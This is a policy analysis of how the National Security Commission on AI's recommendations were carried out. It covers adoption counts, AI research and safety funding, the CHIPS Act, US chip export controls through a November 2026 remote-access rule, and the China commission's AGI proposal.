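The commission's proposed safeguards were less successful than its plans for adoption. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) lists several, including mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems, and a task force to recommend legal restrictions on the government's use of AI. In late 2021 Congress was considering two of the commission's safeguards for the fiscal 2022 bill, according to Wired. One was the proposal for full-time responsible-AI officials, and the other was a requirement to formally assess the risks to privacy and civil liberties from any AI system involving Americans. Stanford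 HAI's summary of the final act does not list either safeguard.

Some of this returned a year later in weaker or narrower form. The fiscal 2023 defense act gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to issue policies on buying and using AI that considered civil rights and the risk of a system degrading or failing. Other agencies had to keep inventories of their AI uses and publish what they lawfully could, but Congress exempted the Pentagon. In March 2024 the White House budget office went further, requiring agencies to test AI systems and assess their effects before using them in ways that could affect people's safety or rights. The office was responding most directly to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but it was also acting under the defense act. The Trump administration replaced the guidance in April 2025 but kept testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses. Neither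 version covers national-security systems, which were the commission's main subject.

Congress mostly asked about testing and standards for military AI without setting any. The 2021 act told the defense secretary to assess whether the Pentagon had the staff and resources to ensure that the AI it bought was "ethically and responsibly developed", and to brief Congress on the results. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the act sets no concrete benchmark for that phrase, so its meaning would depend largely on which experts the department chose. The firm also saw a possible tension between this requirement and the department's task of maintaining its technological superiority. The performance metrics in the 2022 act cover areas such as staff skills, investment, war games and logistics. They would measure how widely the military used AI but not how often the AI failed. None of the summaries includes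 an order for the "entirely new type" of testing that the commission had called for.

Recommendations to adopt AI became law more easily than recommendations to restrain it, which fits the claim that competition pushed safety aside. But legislators find it easier to order a study than to impose a rule, whatever the subject. Many of the Solarium commission's cybersecurity proposals in the 2021 act also require someone to assess, evaluate or report, even though few people argue that cybersecurity slows the country down.

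### The published counts

The figure usually given for the commission's success is 19 recommendations included in the fiscal 2021 act. It appears in several places but always comes from the commission. Wired attributes it to the commission, and Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, gave the same number to the AI newsletter The Batch for its item *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). In its closing statement, reported in ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, the commission gave the number as "over 19".

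The count of 19 recommendations that became law is plausible but generous, because Wired's examples include a change in who oversaw the Joint AI Center that was less than the commission had asked for. Nineteen is also under a fifth of the 101 recommendations in the commission's July and October 2020 sets alone, although many of those were for agencies to carry out and needed no law.

The same newsletter item in The Batch also gave a much larger figure, reporting that Congress had enacted the commission's recommendations in "over 190 laws this year alone", and credited this to Wired. The Wired article does not contain that number, but it reports 19 recommendations in one defense bill. The most likely explanation is that someone added a zero and wrote "laws" instead of "recommendations". The claim is impossible in any case, because the fiscal 2022 defense bill, which Biden signed in the last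 week of 2021, was only the 81st public law on any subject from the Congress that had opened that January.

According to an estimate circulating online, Congress or the executive branch had adopted about 20 percent of the recommendations by December 2024. People who repeat it cite Stanford HAI's summary of the fiscal 2022 act and the December 2024 report of the House task force on AI. The Stanford summary can't support the estimate, because it covers a single act and contains no adoption rate. The task force, the only other source cited, put the number of recommendations at 543, while GovCIO Media counted "more than 60" in the final report. Twenty percent would be about 109 adopted recommendations by the task force's count and about 12 by GovCIO Media's, so the percentage means little without the total. The counts probably differ because one includes every step in the blueprints and the other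 only the main proposals.

### The Solarium comparison

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is a better measure because it published a status for each of its recommendations. In August 2021 it rated 22 percent of the 82 recommendations in its main report as fully implemented, according to FCW's *New Solarium report highlights policy strides, funding stumbling blocks* (2021). A year later, the *2022 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2022) put the figure at 25 of 82, or 30.5 percent. Adding the recommendations from the commission's later papers brought the total to 33 of 116, or 28.4 percent.

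Ma and Montgomery defined implementation loosely, counting a recommendation as implemented if Congress had put it into law, the executive branch had begun work on it, or there were definite signs that work would start soon. They warned that implementation "is not the same as success". MeriTalk later reported that Congress had implemented about 70 percent of the recommendations. The increase is easier to believe if the later figure includes recommendations nearing implementation, since those and the implemented ones already totaled nearly 60 percent in 2022.

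Other bodies that scored themselves got similar results. The House Future of Defense Task Force's *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023) rated 14 of the panel's 55 recommendations, about 25 percent, as fully or nearly fully implemented. *Congress Poised To Enact Unprecedented Cyber Defense Legislation* (2020), from the think tank FDD, reports that commissions that did not follow a disaster have historically had an average of about 31 percent of their recommendations adopted in full. If the AI commission's 20 percent is roughly right, its record was ordinary or slightly below, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it took over American AI policy. However, the commission made an unusually large number of small proposals, and the low share adopted could still include the ones that mattered most.

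The Solarium commission had a clear advantage over the AI commission because four of its members were sitting legislators. Senators Angus King and Ben Sasse and Representatives Mike Gallagher and Jim Langevin sponsored its proposals and steered them through Congress. FDD credits them with getting 25 of the commission's 52 legislative proposals into the fiscal 2021 act. The AI commission had no members of Congress and had to persuade legislators to sponsor its drafts. It also had not finished its main report when the act passed, whereas the Solarium commission had published its own nine months earlier.

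Congress put 25 of the Solarium commission's recommendations into law in January 2021, but that August the commission rated 22 percent of its recommendations, about 18, as fully implemented. The shortfall was partly due to a lack of funding. "Authorizing an activity doesn't do much good without funding behind it," Laura Bate, a senior director at the commission, said when it released the figures. One of her examples was a program at NIST to train cybersecurity workers. Congress had authorized it in the January law, but the president's next budget request included no money for it.

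## How much of the proposed money was provided

Congress provided more money for chip factories than the AI commission had requested, but only about a quarter of the commission's request for civilian AI research. Both the commission's plan and the federal budget set aside very little money specifically for AI safety.

### The request

NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix to the final report, lists the cost of the commission's proposals. The table below shows the largest items and the small ones for testing and oversight.

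| Purpose | Request | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Non-defense AI research | $2 billion in fiscal 2022, doubling each year to $32 billion in 2026 | Grants, fellowships and shared equipment, through civilian agencies |
| Pentagon AI research | $8 billion a year | AI research and development across the department |
| National Technology Foundation | $1 billion in 2022, rising to $20 billion in 2026 | Moving research toward the market in eight fields, including AI |
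| Chips | About $34 billion in all | $15 billion in factory grants; the rest for chip research and packaging |
| Education | $8.2 billion, once | A new National Defense Education Act |
| Intelligence technology | $1 billion a year | Technologies named in the national intelligence strategy |
| Testing and oversight | $47.7 million a year | Responsible-AI officials, a NIST testbed and independent testing centers |

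The commission proposed $62 billion for non-defense research over five years, $32 billion of it in the last year. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the blueprint for this part of the plan, gives a baseline of about $1 billion in fiscal 2020. The commission was worried that professors were leaving for industry and that technical and ethical standards were lagging behind the technology. The $32 billion target is about a sixth of the $192.2 billion that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) estimates the government spent on all research and development in fiscal 2025.

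The $40 billion figure comes from the letter at the front of the report, where Schmidt and Work called it "a modest down payment on future breakthroughs" but did not break it down. The obvious match is the $32 billion for civilian agencies in 2026 plus the Pentagon's $8 billion, which would make $40 billion the plan's yearly cost at its peak. Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, also read it as an annual sum, but described it as additional spending. If the match is right, "additional" is slightly wrong, because both parts include money the agencies were already getting.

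Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) put the total of the commission's whole funding table above $170 billion and called it "aspirational". Adding up the table probably counts some money twice, because the commission listed its proposed technology foundation among the agencies that would spend the $32 billion.

### Civilian AI research

NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, collects AI spending figures from the agencies each year. The next table compares these figures with the request, in billions of dollars.

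| Fiscal year | Requested | Provided | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 2.9, including some Pentagon research | 146% |
| 2023 | 4 | 3.1, including some Pentagon research | 78% |
| 2024 | 8 | 3.1 | 39% |
| 2025 | 16 | 3.3 (estimate) | 21% |
| 2026 | 32 | 2.2 (president's proposal) | 7% |

The last three figures come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), after subtracting the Pentagon's share. They bring the five-year total to about $14.7 billion, $47 billion less than the commission wanted. The 2026 figure is what President Trump proposed, and Congress has since passed its own appropriations for that year. If Congress kept civilian AI research at its 2025 level, the government would have provided about a tenth of the $32 billion, and the five-year total would still be about a quarter of the request.

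Spending exceeded the target in 2022 partly because the official count had become broader. NITRD's totals included the Pentagon's AI research only from the fiscal 2023 supplement onward, according to GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022). People still often call the later totals "non-defense". CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, for example, gives roughly $3.3 billion in non-defense research for fiscal 2025. The president's request for that year was $3.3 billion, but it included $314 million for DARPA and $233 million for the rest of the Pentagon in core AI research alone, according to Federal Budget IQ. The 2026 supplement also gives about $3.3 billion for 2025 without the Pentagon, but the match is a coincidence that arose because agencies had by then reported more AI work elsewhere in their budgets.

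The total depends more on whether it includes projects that are only partly about AI. NITRD separates "core" projects, which are mainly about AI, from projects in fields such as robotics or data management that have an AI component. More than half of the civilian total for 2025 is in the second group, and the National Institutes of Health reported most of that. Core civilian AI research came to $1.6 billion, a tenth of the commission's target for the year.

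Congress had not authorized a program at the proposed scale for appropriators to fund. The National AI Initiative Act, which passed just before the final report, authorized a little over $1 billion for three civilian agencies in fiscal 2021 and modest increases after that. The table below compares the amounts the act authorized for 2025 with what the agencies reported for core and related work combined.

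| Agency | Authorized for 2025 | Reported for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $1,060 million | $890 million |
| Energy Department | $262 million | $560 million |
| NIST | $93 million | $56 million |

The act and the supplement may count AI work slightly differently, but the gaps are large. NIST, which is charged with reducing risks to safety, privacy and security, got the smallest share of its authorized sum. The Energy Department, which runs the government's scientific supercomputers, got more than double its authorized sum.

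Funding for the university institutes also fell short, though the sums were smaller. The commission wanted $200 million a year for three years to add 30 National AI Research Institutes, which are groups of universities that study a shared AI problem. Federal agencies provided $77.9 million for all the institutes in 2022, $118.5 million in 2023 and $69 million in 2024.

Ambrose (2024) pointed out in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* that spending caps for fiscal 2024 and 2025 made further increases very hard. Private American investment in AI also grew far beyond anything the government was considering, reaching more than $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS. That weakens the case for public spending on anything companies will pay for themselves, though not for the neglected research the commission had in mind. SCSP (2024), the commission's successor body, did not think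 private investment was enough. It complained that federal spending on AI research fell "far short" of the $32 billion target and said the gap threatened "America's technological dominance".

Even appropriated money may not reach researchers. At a congressional hearing reported by Scientific American, lawmakers asked the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants and about "very large discrepancies" between planned spending and actual allocations for 2026.

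### The Pentagon

According to Peterson, the Pentagon was spending about $1.5 billion on AI research in 2021, and the commission wanted that to reach $8 billion a year by 2025. Whether it did depends almost entirely on how AI research is defined. NITRD's 2026 supplement lists about $810 million for the department in 2024 and $850 million in 2025, with $640 million proposed for 2026. By that count, the Pentagon provided about a tenth of the request.

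GovWin's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* gives $20.9 billion for "programs related to" AI and machine learning in the department's 2025 request, two and a half times what the commission wanted. This kind of count can include the full cost of a program in which AI is only one part, such as a drone that uses image software. The commission's figure was for AI research and development, so NITRD's count is the closer match, but it is probably too low, since even the 2021 baseline was higher. Neither count is enough to say confidently whether the Pentagon did what the commission asked.

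### The CHIPS and Science Act

The commission did much better on chips. Its six microelectronics proposals totaled about $34 billion, close to the "perhaps $35 billion" that Schmidt and Work mentioned in their letter. In August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which appropriated about $52.7 billion for the industry. That included $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, compared with the $15 billion in factory grants the commission had proposed. Another $11 billion went to Commerce Department research programs, including the National Semiconductor Technology Center and the advanced packaging program, both of which the commission had wanted funded.

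Congress had authorized the chip programs in the fiscal 2021 defense bill, and supporters were already seeking money for them when the commission backed the funding in its final report. A shortage of chips for cars also gave legislators a reason to act that had little to do with AI.

The act itself provided money for chip manufacturers, but its "Science" half mostly authorized spending that Congress then had to appropriate each year. It authorized about $81 billion for NSF over five years and large sums for the Energy Department and NIST. For fiscal 2024, it authorized more than $15 billion for NSF, and Congress provided about $9 billion.

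The commission's most ambitious research proposal, the National Technology Foundation, became something much smaller. The commission wanted an independent agency alongside NSF, with its own presidentially appointed director and board. The foundation would fund the expensive stage between a laboratory result and a product, take more risks than NSF, and have a unit modeled on DARPA. The commission insisted that the foundation's budget not come at NSF's expense.

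Senator Schumer's $100 billion research bill, the Endless Frontier Act, would instead have sent the money through NSF itself, renamed the National Science and Technology Foundation. NSF kept its name, and in 2022 it opened a Directorate for Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships, which the CHIPS and Science Act wrote into law. The directorate has a similar purpose to the foundation the commission proposed, but it is part of NSF and competes with NSF's other divisions for money. The CHIPS and Science Act authorized about $20 billion for the directorate over five years, as much as the commission wanted the foundation to have in 2026 alone. The directorate received well under $1 billion a year in its first years.

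### The shared computing resource

The National AI Research Resource, the commission's shared pool of computing and data for researchers, has done better than the foundation, largely because it could start small. The commission proposed renting most of the computing from companies, to avoid the cost of building a government data center, and suggested starting at $30 million a year.

In January 2023, the federal task force that planned the resource asked for a much larger sum, $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not provide it. NSF instead began a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and companies. The pilot relied partly on computing donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, whose advantage the resource was supposed to offset. A bill to make the resource permanent, the CREATE AI Act, lapsed at the end of that Congress. The proposal survived two changes of president, though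 only as a pilot, and in 2025 NSF began looking for an organization to run a lasting operations center.

### The $32 billion figure returns

In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer and Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, published a roadmap for AI legislation. They wanted federal spending to reach the commission's figure of at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible". To close the gap, they proposed emergency appropriations, which would avoid the spending caps.

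The commission's $32 billion was for AI research and development, while the senators' $32 billion was for "AI innovation", which included unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, repairs to NIST's buildings, computer systems for the export-control office and grants to help local election officials. Some of these are sensible uses of money, but the government could have spent much of the $32 billion without doing much more AI research. Schumer also told reporters that he expected defense spending to be "probably about as large as the non-defense", which would be about four times the commission's request for the Pentagon.

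The roadmap shows how a commission can shape a debate after its deadline has passed. Three years on, the Senate majority leader was using the commission's figure as the official goal, with no new estimate of what the research would cost. The same emergency package combined money for competition with money for safety, which was to include funds for AI testing at NIST, the AI Safety Institute and tools to evaluate models for nuclear risks. Congress did not pass the package, so the safety money was lost too.

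### Money for safety

NITRD does not report a total for AI safety, so any comparison has to use the programs that are plainly about it. The largest new one was the U.S. AI Safety Institute, set up within NIST to test advanced models. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024. NITRD's tables have no separate line for the institute or its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). All of NIST's core AI research, which covers much more than testing advanced models, came to $41.6 million in 2024 and $47.1 million in 2025, with $47.8 million proposed for 2026.

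The clearest case of grant funding is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which began in 2023 and offered about $20 million over two years for research on making machine-learning systems safe. Some of the money came from private philanthropy.

Together, the institute and the grants come to roughly $20 million for 2024, compared with $3.1 billion for civilian AI research, or about $1 in $150. Counting all of NIST's core AI research as safety research, which is too generous, would raise this to about $1 in $60.

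The commission's own plan had a similar balance. Its named items for testing and oversight cost $47.7 million a year, about half a percent of the $10 billion it requested for civilian and Pentagon AI research in 2022. It listed testing, robustness and risk assessment among eleven priorities for the larger research budget, but gave none of them a sum. Another of the eleven was research toward more general AI.

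These ratios are good evidence that dedicated safety work was small, and that a testing institute had little money to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they were testing. They understate total safety spending, because ordinary AI grants also pay for work on reliability and interpretability. In the 2026 supplement, which otherwise focuses on American dominance, agencies describe research on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" under the heading of security. Equal spending would also be a strange goal, because evaluating a model can cost much less than the research needed to build a better one.

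These figures are weaker evidence that competition took money away from safety. If it had, funding for civilian AI research should have grown while safety funding stayed flat, but research funding also stayed flat, at near $3 billion. The president's 2026 proposal would have cut it by about a third while slightly raising NIST's core AI budget. The chip subsidies are better evidence for the claim, since Congress provided $39 billion for manufacturing and, two years later, up to $10 million for the safety institute. But chip factories cost billions of dollars each, and the institute did not exist when Congress voted for the subsidies.

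## Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools

The AI commission's plan for microelectronics was to subsidize American chip factories and to slow China down by limiting what it could buy. The Biden administration imposed such limits in October 2022, but it went well beyond the commission's advice by blocking sales of AI chips, which the commission had been willing to allow.

### What the commission proposed

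The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in designing and making advanced chips. Each generation of manufacturing fits more circuitry into the same space. The industry labels generations in nanometers, with 7 followed by 5 and then 3. If the best factories were making 3-nanometer chips, the goal would have been to keep China at 7 or worse.

Export controls were meant to help, but the commissioners were cautious about them. *Technology Protection*, chapter 14 of NSCAI's final report, warned that too much protection could stifle American innovation. The commissioners also doubted that the government had the technical staff to design good controls. A 2018 law had required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" to control, but more than two years later the department had not named any.

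NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) describes algorithms as a poor target for export controls because many were public and many ordinary products used them. Data raised similar problems. The commission therefore focused on hardware, particularly the machines that make advanced chips. China relied on foreign suppliers for its best chips, and firms in the United States and allied countries dominated the market for the machines. The commissioners cited jet engines as a precedent, crediting American export controls with holding back for nearly 30 years China's efforts to build a modern military engine.

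The most important machines are lithography tools, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and costs $150 million to $400 million per machine, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. Older "immersion" tools use a longer wavelength and sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the silicon. Chipmakers can print finer features with immersion tools by exposing the same silicon several times.

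Van Gerven reported in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* that the commission asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to "establish a policy of presumptive denial of export licenses" for sales to China of tools able to make chips at 16 nanometers or below. The commission considered chips in that range the most useful for advanced AI. Denying licenses would also make it harder for Chinese factories to repair or replace machines they already had.

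The commission's draft was much more lenient about the chips themselves. The commission argued that controls on general-purpose chips probably wouldn't work, because many countries could make them, and that American industry would suffer if the United States acted alone. For high-end AI chips, its concern was human rights. American chips were reportedly powering a supercomputer used for mass surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The commission therefore proposed a ban on exports for mass surveillance, a promise from sellers that their buyers would not use the chips for human rights abuses, and quarterly reports on sales to China. The commissioners stressed that this was not a licensing requirement, which they thought would cause delay and uncertainty.

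### The October 2022 rules

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls, issued rules that CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called the most expansive export-control action in decades. The table compares the rules with the commission's proposals.

| Subject | Commission, 2021 | BIS rules, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | No license; sellers certify how buyers will use them and report sales | A license, normally refused, for chips above two performance thresholds |
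| Chipmaking tools | Normally refuse licenses for tools able to make chips at 16 nanometers or below, together with the Netherlands and Japan | A license for American items going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, without waiting for allies |
| Supercomputers | No performance limit | A license for items going into Chinese machines of 100 petaflops or more |
| People | No limit on Americans' work | A license for Americans who help advanced Chinese factories make chips |

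A chip needed a license if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip could do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both. It could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

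The rules covered factories making processors with advanced transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, working memory at 18 nanometers or below, or storage chips with at least 128 layers. The processor threshold is close to the commission's. BIS also applied the rules to many chips that foreign companies made with American technology, so Nvidia could not avoid the rules by shipping directly from a factory in Taiwan.

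The Biden administration had also dropped the idea of a fixed lead. Three weeks before the rules came out, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats that phrase as the starting point for the controls. Steinfeld (2025) records that Sullivan was speaking at a summit held by SCSP, the commission's private successor, so he rejected something very like the commission's own target in front of many of the people who had written it. Part of the policy had already become public before the speech, on September 1, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

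The October 2022 controls covered chips, computers, chipmaking equipment and related software, technology and services. BIS first controlled the weights of advanced AI models in January 2025. Weights are the numbers a developer adjusts during training and the part of a model a thief would most want to copy. Transformer mistakenly writes that the 2022 controls also covered them.

The commission's main proposal, which concerned chipmaking tools, was only partly carried out. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls in 2023, which covered some immersion lithography machines. But Chinese buyers still spent $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. This was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of the toolmakers' revenue. AEI reports that immersion machines still face looser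 restrictions than EUV machines. An article in Lawfare argued that the administration had acted at the right time, despite some flaws in the rules. The spending figures suggest that acting without the allies made the controls less effective, because Chinese companies could keep buying tools while the governments negotiated.

The commission's report recommended something much milder than the ban on AI chips, so it is hard to credit or blame the report for the ban. The stronger link between the commission and the ban is through people.

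### Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan

Transformer, summarizing reporting by WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to people who had overlapped at Georgetown's CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. All three took technology posts in the Biden White House. Matheny, the commissioner who ran CSET, had earlier studied existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

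CSET had already argued publicly for controls of this kind. In CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Saif Khan proposed that the United States and its allies limit China's access to chipmaking inputs. Khan joined the National Security Council staff in April 2021.

WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* describes Chhabra and Matheny approaching Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at Commerce. Estevez told WIRED that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while Commerce, which also has to promote economic growth, wanted a narrower policy. Late in Biden's term, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the controls "speed bumps" and said that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

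This is good evidence that former CSET staff helped start and widen the controls, but much weaker evidence that they did so because of existential risk. BIS gave a military reason for the rules, which someone who had never thought about AGI could have accepted. Matheny left the White House to run RAND in July 2022, three months before the rules came out, so he could have shaped the policy but was not there when officials finished it. He was also one of the fifteen commissioners who unanimously approved a report that did not ask for licenses on AI chips, though he may have accepted a compromise in 2021 or changed his mind by 2022.

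People often also point to the funding of CSET and RAND, which both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay opposing the controls, argues that former CSET officials "heavily influenced" Sullivan's thinking. Both organizations also do much ordinary national-security research, and a grant does not show what a former employee told Sullivan in a meeting. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this.

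### Why safety advocates disagreed about the controls

Restricting chips appealed to safety advocates before it became a policy toward China. The general idea, called compute governance, is to use control over computing power to influence how people develop AI. The Cairo Review essay traces the idea's early popularity to people working on alignment, and mentions a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI that treated computing power as a key factor. Anyone who obtains an algorithm can copy it for almost nothing, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. A government that knows where the chips are therefore has some idea of who could train a dangerous model.

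Someone who mainly wants the United States to beat China can support chip controls because they slow China down. A safety advocate can support the same controls because they reduce the number of developers at the frontier, and because a large lead leaves time for caution. American companies with a two-year lead could spend six months testing a model and still release it first, but with a one-month lead they would fall behind.

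This argument depends on the leader using the time for safety. The 2022 rules did not require American companies to do that, and those companies compete with each other as well as with China. An American company two years ahead of its closest Chinese rival may be only two weeks ahead of another American company.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made both kinds of argument. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2024 he was arguing that an alliance of democracies should build AI quickly and limit its rivals' access to chips. He has also argued that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. These views are compatible if the race will happen anyway, because then the best outcome may be for the more careful side to win. But someone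 who believes this has to consider how much the controls speed up the race.

Critics think they speed it up a great deal. The Cairo Review essay makes three main arguments:

- China has to take part in any global safety agreement, and a policy of holding it back makes that participation unlikely.
- If both governments believe that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage, the one that is behind may consider attacking data centers or moving against Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made.
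- The controls have not kept Chinese companies from building strong models. DeepSeek released two around the start of 2025, in some cases without the safeguards against help with biological or nuclear weapons that American companies use.

The first argument is right that China's cooperation is needed, but it overstates the effect of the controls. While the chip rules were in force, the two governments held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed that November on human control of nuclear decisions. In February 2025, China presented its own AI safety institute at a summit in Paris, in a meeting the essay's author attended. The controls may have made cooperation narrower or slower, but they did not prevent it. The second argument is harder to test and more worrying, because a country will feel the pressure most strongly if it thinks it is about to lose, and the controls are meant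 to widen the gap.

The evidence on whether the controls slowed China is mixed. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, said the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, and gave the controls much of the credit. But Phenomenal World (2025) judged the controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Both could be right, since China could fall behind on chips now and still build an industry that no foreign government can control later. If it did, compute governance would lose much of its value for safety, because Washington could no longer track or withhold the chips that mattered. Industry and university leaders had given the commission a similar warning in 2019.

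### Later rules and the American technology stack

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by making a version of the A100 for China with slower connections to other chips. It had the same processing power as the original but stayed under the limit on connection speed. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, issued in October 2023, dropped the connection test and added a measure of processing power relative to a chip's size, so that companies could not get around the limit on processing power by joining many small, powerful chips. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to more Chinese companies and more kinds of chipmaking tools.

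On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued his administration's last and most ambitious chip rule, which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes it as a framework for the worldwide spread of AI models and large clusters of chips. The rule sorted countries into tiers and included the first control on model weights. It was closer to what safety advocates had wanted from compute governance, because it would have covered much more than China and addressed model theft. But most of the world would have needed Washington's permission to build large data centers, and many companies and allies objected. WIRED's *Why 'Beating China' in AI Brings Its Own Risks* reported experts' concern that American policy ignored the benefits of working with China.

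In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, argued that the United States would win if the world ran on "the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and models. On this view, denying Nvidia chips to Chinese developers turns customers for American technology into customers for Huawei. Some of Trump's advisers also rejected the idea that AGI was near, which removes one of the main reasons to keep chips from a rival almost regardless of the consequences. Nvidia stood to profit from looser controls, but the argument for them is serious and resembles the commission's own doubts about controlling chips.

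The policy was less consistent than the argument for it. In April 2025 the administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, then reversed itself that summer. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which scores about 15,800 on the controls' measure of processing performance, more than three times the original limit.

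BIS issued a rule on January 13, 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the rule replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse a license with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level. A presidential proclamation in the same week imposed a 25 percent tariff on covered chips imported for customers outside the United States. Buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely, and BIS required an independent laboratory to check each shipment before it left the country. These conditions mostly concern who gets the chips and what the chips can do, and the laboratory check cannot show whether a model trained on them is safe.

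Few chips reached China under the new policy. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). But BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 11, including 150,000 for the Chinese technology company Tencent, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China.

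### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting time in a data center abroad. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese parent need a license to receive advanced chips (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The guidance covered a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia but left open what the company could rent from someone else.

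A BIS rule on renting chips took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is a combined 12 million on the same processing measure, or about 760 H200s. If a data center in Norway buys 5,000 H200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary, the seller needs a license even though no chips go to China. Data centers already providing that much computing have 90 days to get a license.

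BIS also restored some earlier license requirements and added new ones for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass chips on to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the result as much closer scrutiny of sales to foreign data centers.

The rule followed a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company alleged to have helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties were already pushing for stricter controls in the year-end defense bill. In its announcement, BIS (2026) took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In 2022, too, the pressure for wider controls had come from outside Commerce.

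The new rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but the government still sought to control models. A June analysis by Mayer Brown (2026) describes a government letter that treated remote use of an advanced AI model as an export, even if the user never received a copy. The firm notes that BIS had taken the opposite position on remote access to software in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014.

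## The China commission's call for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI

In November 2024, three years after the AI commission closed, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, or the China commission) proposed a national program to build AGI before China could. The USCC, an older congressional body, wanted to model the program on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. The AI commission had never suggested anything like this. Its 2021 report had a short passage on AGI, which included a call for research on value alignment.

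### A standing commission on China

Congress created the China commission (USCC) in October 2000, through the defense bill for fiscal 2001. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* describes the commission's task as telling Congress how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. The commission has no end date and reports every year. The party leaders in the House and Senate each choose three of its twelve members, who serve two-year terms. The executive branch chooses none, whereas cabinet secretaries picked three of the AI commission's fifteen members.

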